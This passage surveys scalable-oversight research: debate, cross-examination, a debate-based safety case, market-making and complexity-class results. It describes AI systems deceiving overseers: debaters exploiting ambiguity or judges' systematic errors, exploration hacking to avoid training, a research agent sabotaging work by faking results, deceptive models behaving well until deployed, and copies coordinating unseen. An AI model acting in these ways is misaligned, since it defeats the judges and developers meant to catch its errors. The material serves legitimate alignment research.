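*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, although stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The comparison used only one pair of arguing models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI judges do so. An opponent may raise the right objection, but the judge still has to recognise that it is right.

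### Questioning an earlier copy

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested the premise on people in late 2019. Debaters argued about tricky physics questions before judges who didn't know the answers. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often evaded challenges by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or changing the subject. Debates didn't work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

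The researchers then made the debates more structured. Each debater broke its argument into a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. Liars responded by exploiting ambiguity. One debate was about what happens when the air escapes from a large bubble inside an iceberg floating in a tub. The liar argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not rise, because the air no longer takes up space below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water rise, but there is no increase. The liar could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged.

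Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The honest debater asks a copy of its opponent, saved just after the opponent made the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If copies answer consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If their answers conflict, it can show the judge the contradiction. Most of the questioning happens outside the main debate and takes little of the judge's time.

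A model can easily be copied and restored to an earlier state, but a person can't, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room. They also suspected that cross-examination makes training unstable, since a debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies, and they thought the resulting game might have no equilibrium. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which an honest debater knows an argument is wrong but can't find the flaw.

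### From a winning strategy to an honest system

Even if honesty is the best strategy in debate, a model trained by debate may not be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for the model to be honest. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. "Honest" here means only that the agent's outputs are correct.

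The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by any change in its behaviour, small or large.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

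Evidence that rewards have stopped rising is not enough to establish the first claim, because a model might deliberately avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. This tactic is called exploration hacking. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and call this a major gap.

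For the second claim, they imagine a procedure that would take far too long to run, in which the judge rules on every branch of the argument tree. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers must be mostly true. Obfuscated arguments could make debate's answers differ from the procedure's, so the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, in which one model divides a claim into sub-claims, the other gives each a probability, and the first chooses which probability to contest. This method gives useful answers only if small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion, a condition called stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in their original proof's definition of stability.

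The second requirement depends on the judge. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic mistakes, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. A dishonest debater might also give a word different meanings in separate sub-claims. Cross-examination could expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Elasky and colleagues tested only a narrow part of the second claim, namely whether debate makes a weaker judge's verdicts more accurate on tasks where a program can check the answer.

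The third claim relies on continued training. Models debate the agent's answers and actions while it is in use, and developers regularly retrain it on the verdicts. This should correct an agent that behaved well only during its original training. The agent may still do some harm before it is corrected, so the fourth claim is that serious damage would require many bad actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and 0.5% of them are bad, an average of five per run. If sabotage requires 20 bad actions, an average run has too few, but a run that contained all the errors from 20 runs would have 100. Buhl and colleagues rely on resets to keep runs from coordinating, but concede that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating. Their argument doesn't cover settings where a few errors could be catastrophic, and in 2025 they did not think current techniques could make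 the argument strong even for the setting they chose.

They expect the structure of the argument to carry over to better oversight protocols. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* likewise treats the conditions for desirable equilibria as an open question for scalable oversight in general. Most of the conditions also apply to RRM and market-making:

| Condition | Recursive reward modelling | Market-making |
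|---|---|---|
| Training finds the best-rewarded behaviour and no model holds back | Needed for the policy and every helper | Needed for the market-maker and the trader |
| The best-rewarded behaviour is honest | Needed at every level of the tree | Needed for the market-maker's predictions to be true |
| The judge makes few systematic errors | Needed at every level | Needed, because the market-maker learns to predict the judge's errors too |
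| Hidden flaws do not decide the result | Needed, since every helper may miss a flaw | Needed, since the trader may miss a flaw |
| Training continues during use | Needed for the same argument | Needed for the same argument |
| A few mistakes cannot do serious harm | Needed for the same argument | Needed for the same argument |

Debate also requires the two sides to be well matched. A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and the judge can learn little about the whole tree from that path if a weak opponent overlooked a better one.

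## Market-making and the case for predicting the judge's final view

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed a variant of debate in which neither model has a side to defend. One model, the market-maker, predicts what the judge will think once the argument is over, and the other, the trader, looks for an argument that would change the prediction. When the trader can no longer find one, the prediction should match what the judge would conclude after hearing everything relevant.

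### The training procedure

The simplest version deals with yes-or-no questions. Call the question $Q_0$, and let $Q_t$ be the question together with the first $t$ arguments.

1. The market-maker reads $Q_t$ and forecasts $p_t$, the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The trader produces an argument, $x_t$, that is meant to shift this forecast as far as possible in either direction. To find one, it can ask the market-maker for its forecast on any text it likes.
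3. The argument joins the record, which becomes $Q_{t+1}$, and the market-maker makes a new forecast.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the forecast settles or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.
5. The judge reads the question and all the arguments, and gives a probability, $p^*$.
6. The developers use $p^*$ and the series of forecasts to train both models.

Each model trains to make a loss, or penalty, as small as possible. The market-maker's loss at each step is the cross-entropy between its forecast and the judge's final probability:

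$$L_{M,t} = -p^* \log p_t - (1-p^*) \log (1-p_t)$$

This is smallest when $p_t = p^*$. If the judge ends at 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 costs about 0.67 (using natural logarithms) and a forecast of 0.8 costs about 0.78. The trader's loss is the size of the shift it causes, with a minus sign, so that bigger shifts are better:

$$L_{\text{Adv},t} = -\,|p_{t+1} - p_t|$$

Every forecast is compared with $p^*$, including $p_0$, which the market-maker makes before it has seen any argument. The market-maker therefore has to learn to anticipate the arguments. Suppose the question is whether a change to a payment system is safe to release. The change looks fine, so the market-maker starts at 0.8. The trader then points out an error that would charge some customers twice, and the judge ends at 0.2. After enough cases like this, the market-maker will start near 0.2 whenever it sees a change with that kind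 of error. Pointing out the error then no longer shifts the forecast, so the trader has to find a different argument.

After training, the developers keep the market-maker and discard the trader. A user asks a question and gets the market-maker's first forecast, without any exchange of arguments. Hubinger thinks the trader would be of little use by then because its goal is unstable, as it constantly looks for whatever the market-maker has not yet taken into account.

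The trader is rewarded for moving the market-maker's prediction, whereas a debater is rewarded directly by the judge's verdict. A well-trained market-maker predicts the judge's final view, so an argument that would mislead the judge only until someone answered it should not change the prediction, even at first. This protection is weak early in training, when the market-maker predicts the judge badly and the trader can gain reward by exploiting its errors.

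### What a stable price means

The name comes from prediction markets, in which people buy and sell shares that pay $1 if some event happens. If a share in "yes" costs 40 cents, the market is treating the event as about 40% likely. Hubinger considers a trader who can take some action that changes the event's probability. Let the price of "yes" be $p$, so that "no" costs $1-p$, and let the action change the probability to $p'$. With a small budget $b$, the trader's expected profit is

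$$b\,\frac{p'-p}{p} \ \text{ if } p' > p, \qquad b\,\frac{p-p'}{1-p} \ \text{ if } p' < p$$

If a trader has $10 and the price is 40 cents, raising the probability to 0.6 earns an expected $5, and lowering it to 0.2 earns an expected $3.33. The amounts differ, but in both directions the profit grows with the distance from the current price. Market-making simplifies this by using the distance itself as the trader's reward.

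In such a market, if an action could still greatly change the event's probability, somebody could profit by buying shares and then taking that action. A stable price therefore suggests that traders have already allowed for every such action, including those nobody has taken. In market-making, the event is the judge finally answering "yes" and the actions are arguments, so a stable forecast should already reflect every argument that could change the judge's answer. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, meaning a view that further argument would not change.

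The conclusion holds only for arguments that the trader can find and the judge can follow. A settled view can also be false. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might convince a person more than any true one, even after the person has heard all the replies. A reader of the post pointed out that a forecast might also settle because the trader's first argument persuades the judge not to read the rest, and debate has the same weakness.

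Some questions may also take too long to settle. Another reader gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People have argued about that question for centuries and still disagree. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the market-maker learns to predict the judge's opinion at that point, which on a hard question may depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology. Hubinger intended training to continue until the forecast converged, but he could not say how a market-maker would handle a question that needed more rounds than any in its training. He guessed that simply scaling up the methods of the time would produce a deceptive model.

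### Buying the truth from a liar

Hubinger found that his scheme resembled an older one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace imagines hiring an expert who has a lot of evidence on a yes-or-no question but may not show you all of it. You can verify any evidence the expert shows you, but you can't tell what has been left out, and a careful selection could support either answer. You also can't pay the expert only for a true answer, because you don't know which answer is true.

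Grace's solution is to pay the expert each time you change your mind within a set period. If the expert stops while you believe the wrong answer, and the remaining evidence would correct you, the expert misses a payment. The most profitable strategy must therefore leave you with the conclusion that the full evidence supports, even if you haven't seen all of it.

The buyer could cheat by privately accepting the evidence and never admitting to a change of mind. Grace suggests that buyers commit in advance to act, or to bet, on whatever they officially believe when the period ends. Market-making avoids this problem because the trader's reward is computed from the forecasts. However, the trader's arguments don't have to be verified evidence and may include lies. Hubinger would let each trader cross-examine the previous one, as in debate, to expose any lies.

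Christiano considered Grace's scheme and decided that it was untenable, according to Hubinger. An expert who plans ahead can earn the most by splitting the evidence into arbitrarily small pieces. The same problem arises in market-making if the trader cares about its total reward over many rounds. Suppose it has three pieces of evidence about whether a change is safe to release, and the market-maker reacts to each as it comes:

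| Evidence | Forecast | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | |
| All the existing tests pass | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The change affects code that has failed twice this year | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Two engineers have run the new version for a month without trouble | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The trader earns 1.1 by alternating between good and bad news. If it had given all three pieces of news at once, the forecast would have moved from 0.5 to 0.6 and the trader would have earned 0.1. The extra reward comes from the changes of direction, since moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 in ten small steps earns no more than moving it there in one.

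Hubinger's answer is to require per-step myopia, so the trader cares only about the shift caused by its current argument. Such a trader would not give all three pieces at once either. If each piece multiplies the odds by a fixed factor regardless of when it appears, the two favourable pieces together move the forecast from 0.5 to about 0.93. This is the largest possible single shift, so the myopic trader makes it first. In the next round it has only the unfavourable piece left to give, which lowers the forecast to 0.6. All the evidence is out after two rounds, and the trader has nothing to gain by holding any of it back.

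Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a related scheme with ten programs, of which only one or two are likely to be helpful. Any program can propose an action, and any other can challenge it. The programs bet points on what the judge would believe after hearing their arguments, and the judge spends time only on claims where the bets differ widely. Christiano did not know whether this would work. Market-making replaces the crowd's bets with the forecast of a single trained model.

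### A trader that keeps the market guessing

The market-maker in the example responds to evidence only after the trader reveals it. If it correctly predicted that this trader would eventually reveal all three pieces, it would forecast 0.6 from the start and the trader would earn nothing. Hubinger wants this outcome, but it gives the trader a reason to be unpredictable.

One commenter on Hubinger's post showed this with a large number of coin flips. The market-maker and the trader can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge estimates the number of heads by counting those seen so far and adding half the number of unseen coins. If the trader always revealed every coin, the market-maker would forecast the true number immediately and the trader would earn nothing. If the trader instead reveals a few coins at random, the market-maker can't tell which ones the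 judge will see, so each new coin shifts the forecast by about a half and the trader earns something in every round. The final forecast is then wrong because most coins stay hidden.

Hubinger replied that this trader would not be myopic in the sense he meant, because it benefits from how its own habits affect what the market-maker learns. A properly myopic trader treats the market-maker as fixed and picks whichever argument shifts it most at that moment. The commenter then asked how anyone would train such a trader, and guessed that the procedure would not converge on the truth even with unlimited data. By contrast, he thought one could prove that self-play in debate reaches an equilibrium, because debate is a zero-sum game.

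Hubinger agreed that ordinary training would not guarantee the right kind of myopia. Some training methods avoid pushing the model away from it, but developers would have to add something that favours it, and he said it was "still pretty unknown" whether this could work. The protocol therefore depends on myopia without ensuring it. The coin example shows that the requirement is also strict, because a trader can spoil the forecast without any long-term plan if it settles into a habit that training happens to reward.

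### Why short-sightedness might be easier to check

Hubinger nevertheless considers the need for a myopic trader an advantage, because he thinks almost every proposal for safe AI needs some form of myopia. For example, a model trained to imitate a person with assistants might otherwise give answers that make the person easier to predict. Debate needs per-episode myopia, meaning that a debater should care only about winning the current debate. A debater that cares about later debates might behave well throughout training so that developers deploy it, and then behave differently.

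Per-episode myopia seems very hard to verify. Good debaters plan several turns ahead, perhaps drawing out an admission now to use later. An inspector who looks inside the model and finds such planning has to work out whether it stops at the end of the debate. In market-making, a trader has no legitimate reason to plan beyond its current argument, so the inspector only has to detect planning across steps, not measure how far ahead it extends. Hubinger expected this check to be considerably easier, and thought this was the most important difference between the two protocols in guarding against deceptive models.

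This argument has a weakness, because some planning within a step of market-making is normal. Each step is a whole argument, which a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, often after long reasoning. The inspector still has to find out whether a plan continues past the end of the step, which is the same kind of boundary problem as in debate. It may be easier in market-making because the period is shorter, but no experiment has compared the two.

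Hubinger proposed using the market-maker to help the judge check whether a model is still myopic. The judge answers questions about this with access to the market-maker and to tools for examining the model's internal workings. The answer becomes an extra term in the model's loss, whether the model is the trader or the market-maker. As the market-maker gets better at predicting the judge's considered opinion, it should also become a better assistant, provided that its training includes many questions about oversight.

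The arrangement is partly circular, since a market-maker that had already become deceptive would be helping to judge itself. Hubinger hopes to detect planning as soon as it appears, before the model can deceive anyone. Cross-examination doesn't help with this, because it exposes lies in the trader's arguments and the market-maker makes no arguments. Developers also have to keep two different models safe, whereas in debate one model usually plays both sides. Even a market-maker that only forecasts has to ignore the effect of its own forecast on the judge, or it might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

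### Questions without a yes or no

A market-maker that answers only "yes" or "no" has limited use, because it will sometimes be wrong and a bare probability doesn't show the user why. Hubinger extends the method to open questions by having the market-maker predict the text the judge would finally write. A language model already assigns probabilities to possible texts, so it can represent this forecast directly. The market-maker does well if it gave a high probability to the answer the judge writes, and the trader does well if its argument shifts the forecast towards answers that previously had a low probability. After training, the developers draw answers from the market-maker's forecast, and these can include explanations.

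On open questions, Hubinger expected market-making to give better answers than debate. Debate covers only the two positions that the debaters think most convincing. The trader can bring up other positions if they would change the forecast, so the result should be closer to what the judge would think after considering all of them. For the payment system, two debaters might argue over whether to release a change now or delay it by a week, while a trader could suggest releasing it to 1% of customers first.

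The judge has to read more as the trader raises more positions. The commenter with the coins doubted that market-making could settle as much as debate if the judge read the same amount, and he and Hubinger argued about this using the example of adding up a long list of numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, have since generalised the idea to decisions other than forecasts.

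Hubinger also thought that developers could train both models by fine-tuning existing language models. Unlike recursive reward modelling, market-making produces only a system that answers questions. He thought this would be enough if advanced AI is mainly useful for intellectual work, such as advising chief executives or AI researchers. To supervise an agent like the one that translated Bun, developers would have to turn each decision into a question for the market-maker, such as whether a particular change is safe to merge.

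### The experimental record

Hubinger said in 2020 that experiments would be highly valuable, but few people have run any. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts, one of them by Hubinger.

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a small working version of market-making, built as a project for a BlueDot Impact course. The project showed that freely available language models could play the market-maker and the trader. Holmes had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning, so neither model learned from the exchange, and he did not claim to have tested whether the protocol works.

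Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far in *From Competition to Coordination*, using 16 models: five GPT models from OpenAI, seven Qwen3 models from Alibaba and four Llama 3 models from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; CommonsenseQA 2.0, which covers everyday knowledge; Scruples, which contains moral dilemmas based on posts in online advice forums; and ETHICS, which supplied separate sets of questions on common-sense morality and on justice.

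In each trial, the market-maker stated a claim, a reason and a number between 0 and 1. The trader saw this judgement and wrote one sentence intended to change the number as much as possible. The market-maker then judged again, taking the trader's earlier arguments into account. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three numbers lay within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the final judgement with that of the first. The table gives the average change for each family, in percentage points:

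| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3 | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama 3 | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The paper gives −1.00 for the GPT family on justice, but this matches its figures for the individual models only if GPT-4.1 nano is excluded. The average of all five models is −0.31.

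Results varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, and 20 of those falls were in the GPT and Llama families. The largest GPT model whose size is public, gpt-oss-120b, improved slightly on TruthfulQA and got worse on every other test. Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came from one 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by almost 17 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the biggest improvement in the experiment, about 20 points on justice questions.

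Gho and colleagues report that medium-sized models tended to gain the most. They suggest that very small models can't make good use of the arguments, while large ones start with fewer mistakes to correct and may be too confident in their first answers. One exception was the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, which gained 13 points on Scruples, more than any smaller one.

The gains may have little to do with the trader. A model that gets up to ten attempts at a question may correct some mistakes just by reconsidering, and the experiment didn't test a market-maker that revised its answers without hearing any arguments. Gho and colleagues also say that market-making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. This evidence is too limited to rank the two protocols, because they don't describe how they ran the debates or give the results in a table, and they also report that debate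 sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

The stopping rule is also looser than it sounds. Forecasts of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 would count as settled, although the answer has changed from "no" to "yes". A market-maker that kept repeating its first number would also satisfy the rule after three judgements, so a stable number in this experiment doesn't show that the trader has no good arguments left.

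The set-up also differs from Hubinger's proposal in more basic ways. Gho and colleagues prompted their models rather than training them, so the market-maker never learned to anticipate arguments and the trader never learned which ones work. There was also no separate judge to give a verdict. The market-maker answered the question itself, for example by rating how likely an action was to be morally wrong, and the researchers compared its answer with the correct one. The experiment therefore tested whether a model improves its own answers when challenged, but not whether it can predict the considered view of someone less capable.

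The same model played both roles in each trial, so the trader probably shared many of the market-maker's blind spots. The trader was also short-sighted by design. Its prompt contained only the question and the latest judgement, and no reward accumulated across rounds, so it had no incentive to withhold evidence.

Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith from both models. They instructed the trader not to make up information, but also to move the market-maker's number as far as possible, even when it was already right. In one of the paper's examples, the market-maker is already certain that it was not wrong to wash the dishes with dishwashing liquid, so the trader can move the number only by arguing that it was. A trader trained on the size of the shift would be rewarded for any falsehood that moved the number, and nobody has yet tested how well a market-maker resists such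 a trader.

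## What a limited judge can settle in theory

No experiment has yet shown how well any of the three protocols would work with models far more capable than the judge. Theorists have studied a simpler version of the question by asking which problems a judge would decide correctly if it were a fast but limited algorithm and the models played as well as possible.

### The judge as an algorithm

In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, a fast algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so that only the judge's feedback limits what the system can learn.

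Five classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P: an algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: whenever the answer is "yes", there is a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: an algorithm can find the answer in exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps for an input of length $n$.
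- NEXP: whenever the answer is "yes", there is a proof, perhaps exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Each class contains all the earlier ones, and most computer scientists believe that each is larger than the one before.

A judge $H$ who answers a question $q$ alone can settle the problems in P. If a model may offer a supporting proof $x$, the judge can settle those in NP, since the answer is "yes" exactly when some $x$ makes $H$ accept. An opponent who replies with $y$ changes the condition to

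$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

which means that there is an argument $x$ that the judge accepts whatever the reply $y$. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. For each problem in the class, the theorem guarantees that some polynomial-time judge would work. It doesn't guarantee that a real person would judge in that way.

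### Adding eight numbers

The commenter who raised the coin-flip example against market-making also compared the method with debate on a simple addition problem. The judge can add only two numbers at a time, while the models can add a whole list. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 8, 2, 6, which totals 40, and Alice claims in a debate that it totals 43.

1. Alice gives a sum for each half of the list, 21 and 22. The judge confirms that these make 43.
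2. Bob disputes the sum of 3, 8, 2 and 6, which is really 19. Alice says that 3 + 8 = 11 and 2 + 6 = 11, and the judge confirms that 11 + 11 = 22.
3. Bob disputes 2 + 6. The judge adds the two numbers, gets 8 and rules against Alice.

The judge makes three additions instead of seven, and accepts the 21 without checking it because Bob didn't dispute it. Each round halves the list, so a debate about $N$ numbers needs about $\log_2 N$ rounds, or about 20 for a million numbers. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes among the first $2^n$ numbers. After about $n$ rounds, the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

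In market-making, the trader could also claim that the first four numbers add to 21, but the judge would have no reason to believe it. The trader would have to show all seven additions, or $N-1$ for a list of $N$ numbers. The commenter concluded that market-making corresponds to NP, because the judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments alone. In debate, the judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better.

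### Citing the market-maker

Hubinger replied that market-making could settle the sum with a single argument if the trader may cite the market-maker's own predictions. His judge listens to only two kinds of argument:

- A list with one number in it adds up to that number.
- A list adds up to $z$ because the market-maker predicts $x$ for one half and $y$ for the other, and $x + y = z$.

He then argued by induction. If the market-maker predicts the wrong sum for a list of one number, the trader can correct it with the first kind of argument, so only the right forecast is stable. Now suppose the market-maker is right about every list shorter than $N$. For a list of $N$ numbers, the trader can only cite the market-maker's predictions for the two halves. Those predictions are right and the judge can check the addition, so the judge reaches the correct total and again only the right forecast is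 stable. For the eight numbers above, a perfectly trained market-maker would predict 40 immediately, and the trader could cite only 21 + 19.

This moves most of the work from the transcript into training, where the market-maker has to learn the smaller sums first. The judge also has to rely on predictions without being able to check them. The commenter objected that many of these predictions would be wrong early in training, and a judge who accepted them would reward more wrong answers. Another commenter similarly argued that for long lists, even a market-maker that is usually right will probably make a mistake somewhere in the chain of predictions, and training may then fail to reward the correct total.

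### Arguments that run in a circle

The induction works because each sum depends on shorter ones, down to single numbers. Other arguments may never reach such a base case. In the coin-flip commenter's example, the trader defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market-maker's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and defends "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Each equation follows from the other, but both are false. Anyone would notice this with small numbers, but the equations could be so long that the judge can check only the algebra that connects them.

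Hubinger thought the judge could in principle insist on non-circular arguments for anything computable. The commenter agreed but doubted that real people could do it, and compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a person could in principle supply a perfect reward.

Another participant expected training to correct the errors gradually. Once the trader has shifted the forecast with a false prediction, it can earn more by shifting the forecast back. For example, the trader might point out that the last number in a list is 12 and that the market-maker predicts the rest add up to 143, so the total must be 155. A judge who knows that the market-maker is more reliable on simpler questions should find this convincing, and correct answers would then spread from simple questions to harder ones. This is plausible for arithmetic, but many questions outside mathematics have no obvious simpler cases. The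 commenter who raised the problem conceded that it might not matter in practice, since it would require every line of argument to fail in the same way. He and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments.

Debate has some protection against circular arguments, because an opponent can point out any circle that fits into the transcript. For longer circles, one commenter described a rule under which debaters give up some of their score to pursue a claim, and the judge by default trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it. An honest debater whose argument ends in something the judge can check will keep giving up score until the debate gets there, and win. A debater with a circular argument never reaches such a point, so they lose even if they keep giving up score. If they stop pursuing the claim, the honest debater can state a different answer without supporting it, and the two draw because the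 judge trusts neither.

The rule needs two sides that can agree or disagree, so it has no obvious counterpart in market-making. Recursive reward modelling should avoid circles if developers train the helpers in order, starting with tasks a person can rate without help. Training all the helpers together, which Leike and colleagues also suggested, could weaken this protection if helpers begin to rely on each other's reports.

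### When the evidence doesn't fit

The coin flips also show how the length of the transcript limits the judge. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads and the trader reveals one coin at random in each of ten rounds. The judge counts half of the unseen coins as heads, so its final estimate will be 501 on average (six heads plus half of 990), which is 99 too low. The forecast keeps moving and the trader keeps earning until the last round.

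A debate could settle the exact number of heads in about ten rounds. Alice would state how many heads are in each half of the coins, Bob would dispute one half, and they would repeat this on the disputed half until the judge looked at a single coin.

The commenter suspected that market-making would have trouble even with enough rounds to reveal every coin, because a trader that was not myopic in Hubinger's strict sense would still gain by withholding some coins. A cleverer way of judging would also solve the problem, but the commenter thought it unreasonable to expect judges to find one for every question.

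### A ranking of the protocols

Hubinger compared a wider range of proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed a polynomial-time judge who can consult the models during training, and models that respond perfectly to whatever the judge rewards. A protocol reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, some way of judging would make every such model answer correctly. The judge doesn't have to be able to confirm the answer. Within a week he had improved several of the results, including the one for RRM, which he had first placed in PSPACE:

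| Protocol | Class it reaches |
|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP |
| Market-making | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Market-making with pointers | Every problem that a computer can decide |

Pointers are short references to texts that may be too long for the judge to read in full.

Leike and colleagues had made a weaker comparison in 2018. They likened reward modelling without helpers to NP, and each added level of helpers to one more "there is" or "for all". Hubinger's proof goes further by letting the judge consult the model that is being trained. In outline:

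1. Take any problem in EXP and a program that solves it in exponentially many steps.
2. Ask the policy questions such as "What state is the program in after step $i$?" or "What is in memory cell $j$ after step $i$?" These questions stay short even when $i$ is enormous. The number $2^{100}$, for example, has only 31 digits.
3. To rate an answer about step $i$, the judge asks the policy a few questions about step $i-1$ and works out one step of the program. The closer the policy's answer is to the result, the higher the rating.
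4. A reward model learns these ratings, so the best policy gives exactly the answers that the judge works out.
5. The judge knows how the program starts, so the best policy is right about step 0. If it is right about step $i-1$, it is also right about step $i$. By induction it is right about the last step, which contains the answer to the original problem.

The proof for market-making has almost the same structure, except that the trader cites the market-maker's predictions about the previous step. Both proofs therefore depend on answers the judge can't check, as in the example of the sum.

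Cross-examination extends debate in another way, according to Barnes and colleagues. A single intermediate state of a very long computation may be too big for the judge to read, so a liar can describe it vaguely and settle the details later. Under cross-examination, the liar's copies must either contradict each other or commit to a complete record of the computation, and that record must contain a false step. Nobody has to write out the record, so it can be exponentially long, like the proofs in the definition of NEXP.

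All of Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so any protocol except plain debate might reach a larger class than the one listed. Barnes and colleagues point out that plain debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search every possible debate using only as much memory as one transcript takes up.

The ranking is poor evidence that RRM or market-making is more powerful than debate, because the proofs make different assumptions. The judge in the RRM proof believes what the model reports about earlier steps, while the judge in plain debate believes neither side. One commenter thought debate could also solve every decidable problem if its debaters were reliable on all smaller questions. Hubinger had tried to prove something similar and failed, because a debate must be short enough for the judge to read.

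### Best play that no machine can compute

A commenter on the ranking argued that results like these might not apply to real models. In practice, nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, but the three protocols would solve such problems under best play, so nobody can build models that achieve best play. The arguments for the protocols' safety are about best play, and therefore don't cover any model that developers could train. This reasoning assumes that PSPACE is larger than P.

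Another commenter replied that P is only a stand-in for what the judge can do. The objection would then start from the premise that no machine can solve problems that people can't, which is much less plausible. P doesn't closely match human ability anyway. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is among the hardest in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. This commenter valued the theorems as a basic check, much as a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions would make him trust it more. Irving and colleagues had also called their results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

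Hubinger accepted that arguments about equilibrium don't automatically apply to real models, and said that developers would need guarantees that don't depend on equilibrium. The reply about analogies doesn't provide such guarantees. In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win, so one with realistic limits could lose.

### Debate between limited models

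*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that an honest debater can win using only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the paper's protocols, the judge does far less work than the honest debater.

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, some of which require human judgement. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With cross-examination, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$, while the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. Under this protocol, they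 would read a fixed number of sentences.

People's judgements also vary, so in another version Alice gives probabilities. In the paper's example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out one study and estimates a probability of ¾ that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges the estimate, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a clear flaw is close enough to ¾.

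Small errors in such estimates could add up over many steps, so the theorem applies only to tasks with limited sensitivity to them. If changing each judgement's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by less than $K\delta$, the number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. This saves effort only when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$. Even for $K=1$, the published protocol would collect about 20 million human judgements on the challenged step, so a practical version would need much smaller constant factors.

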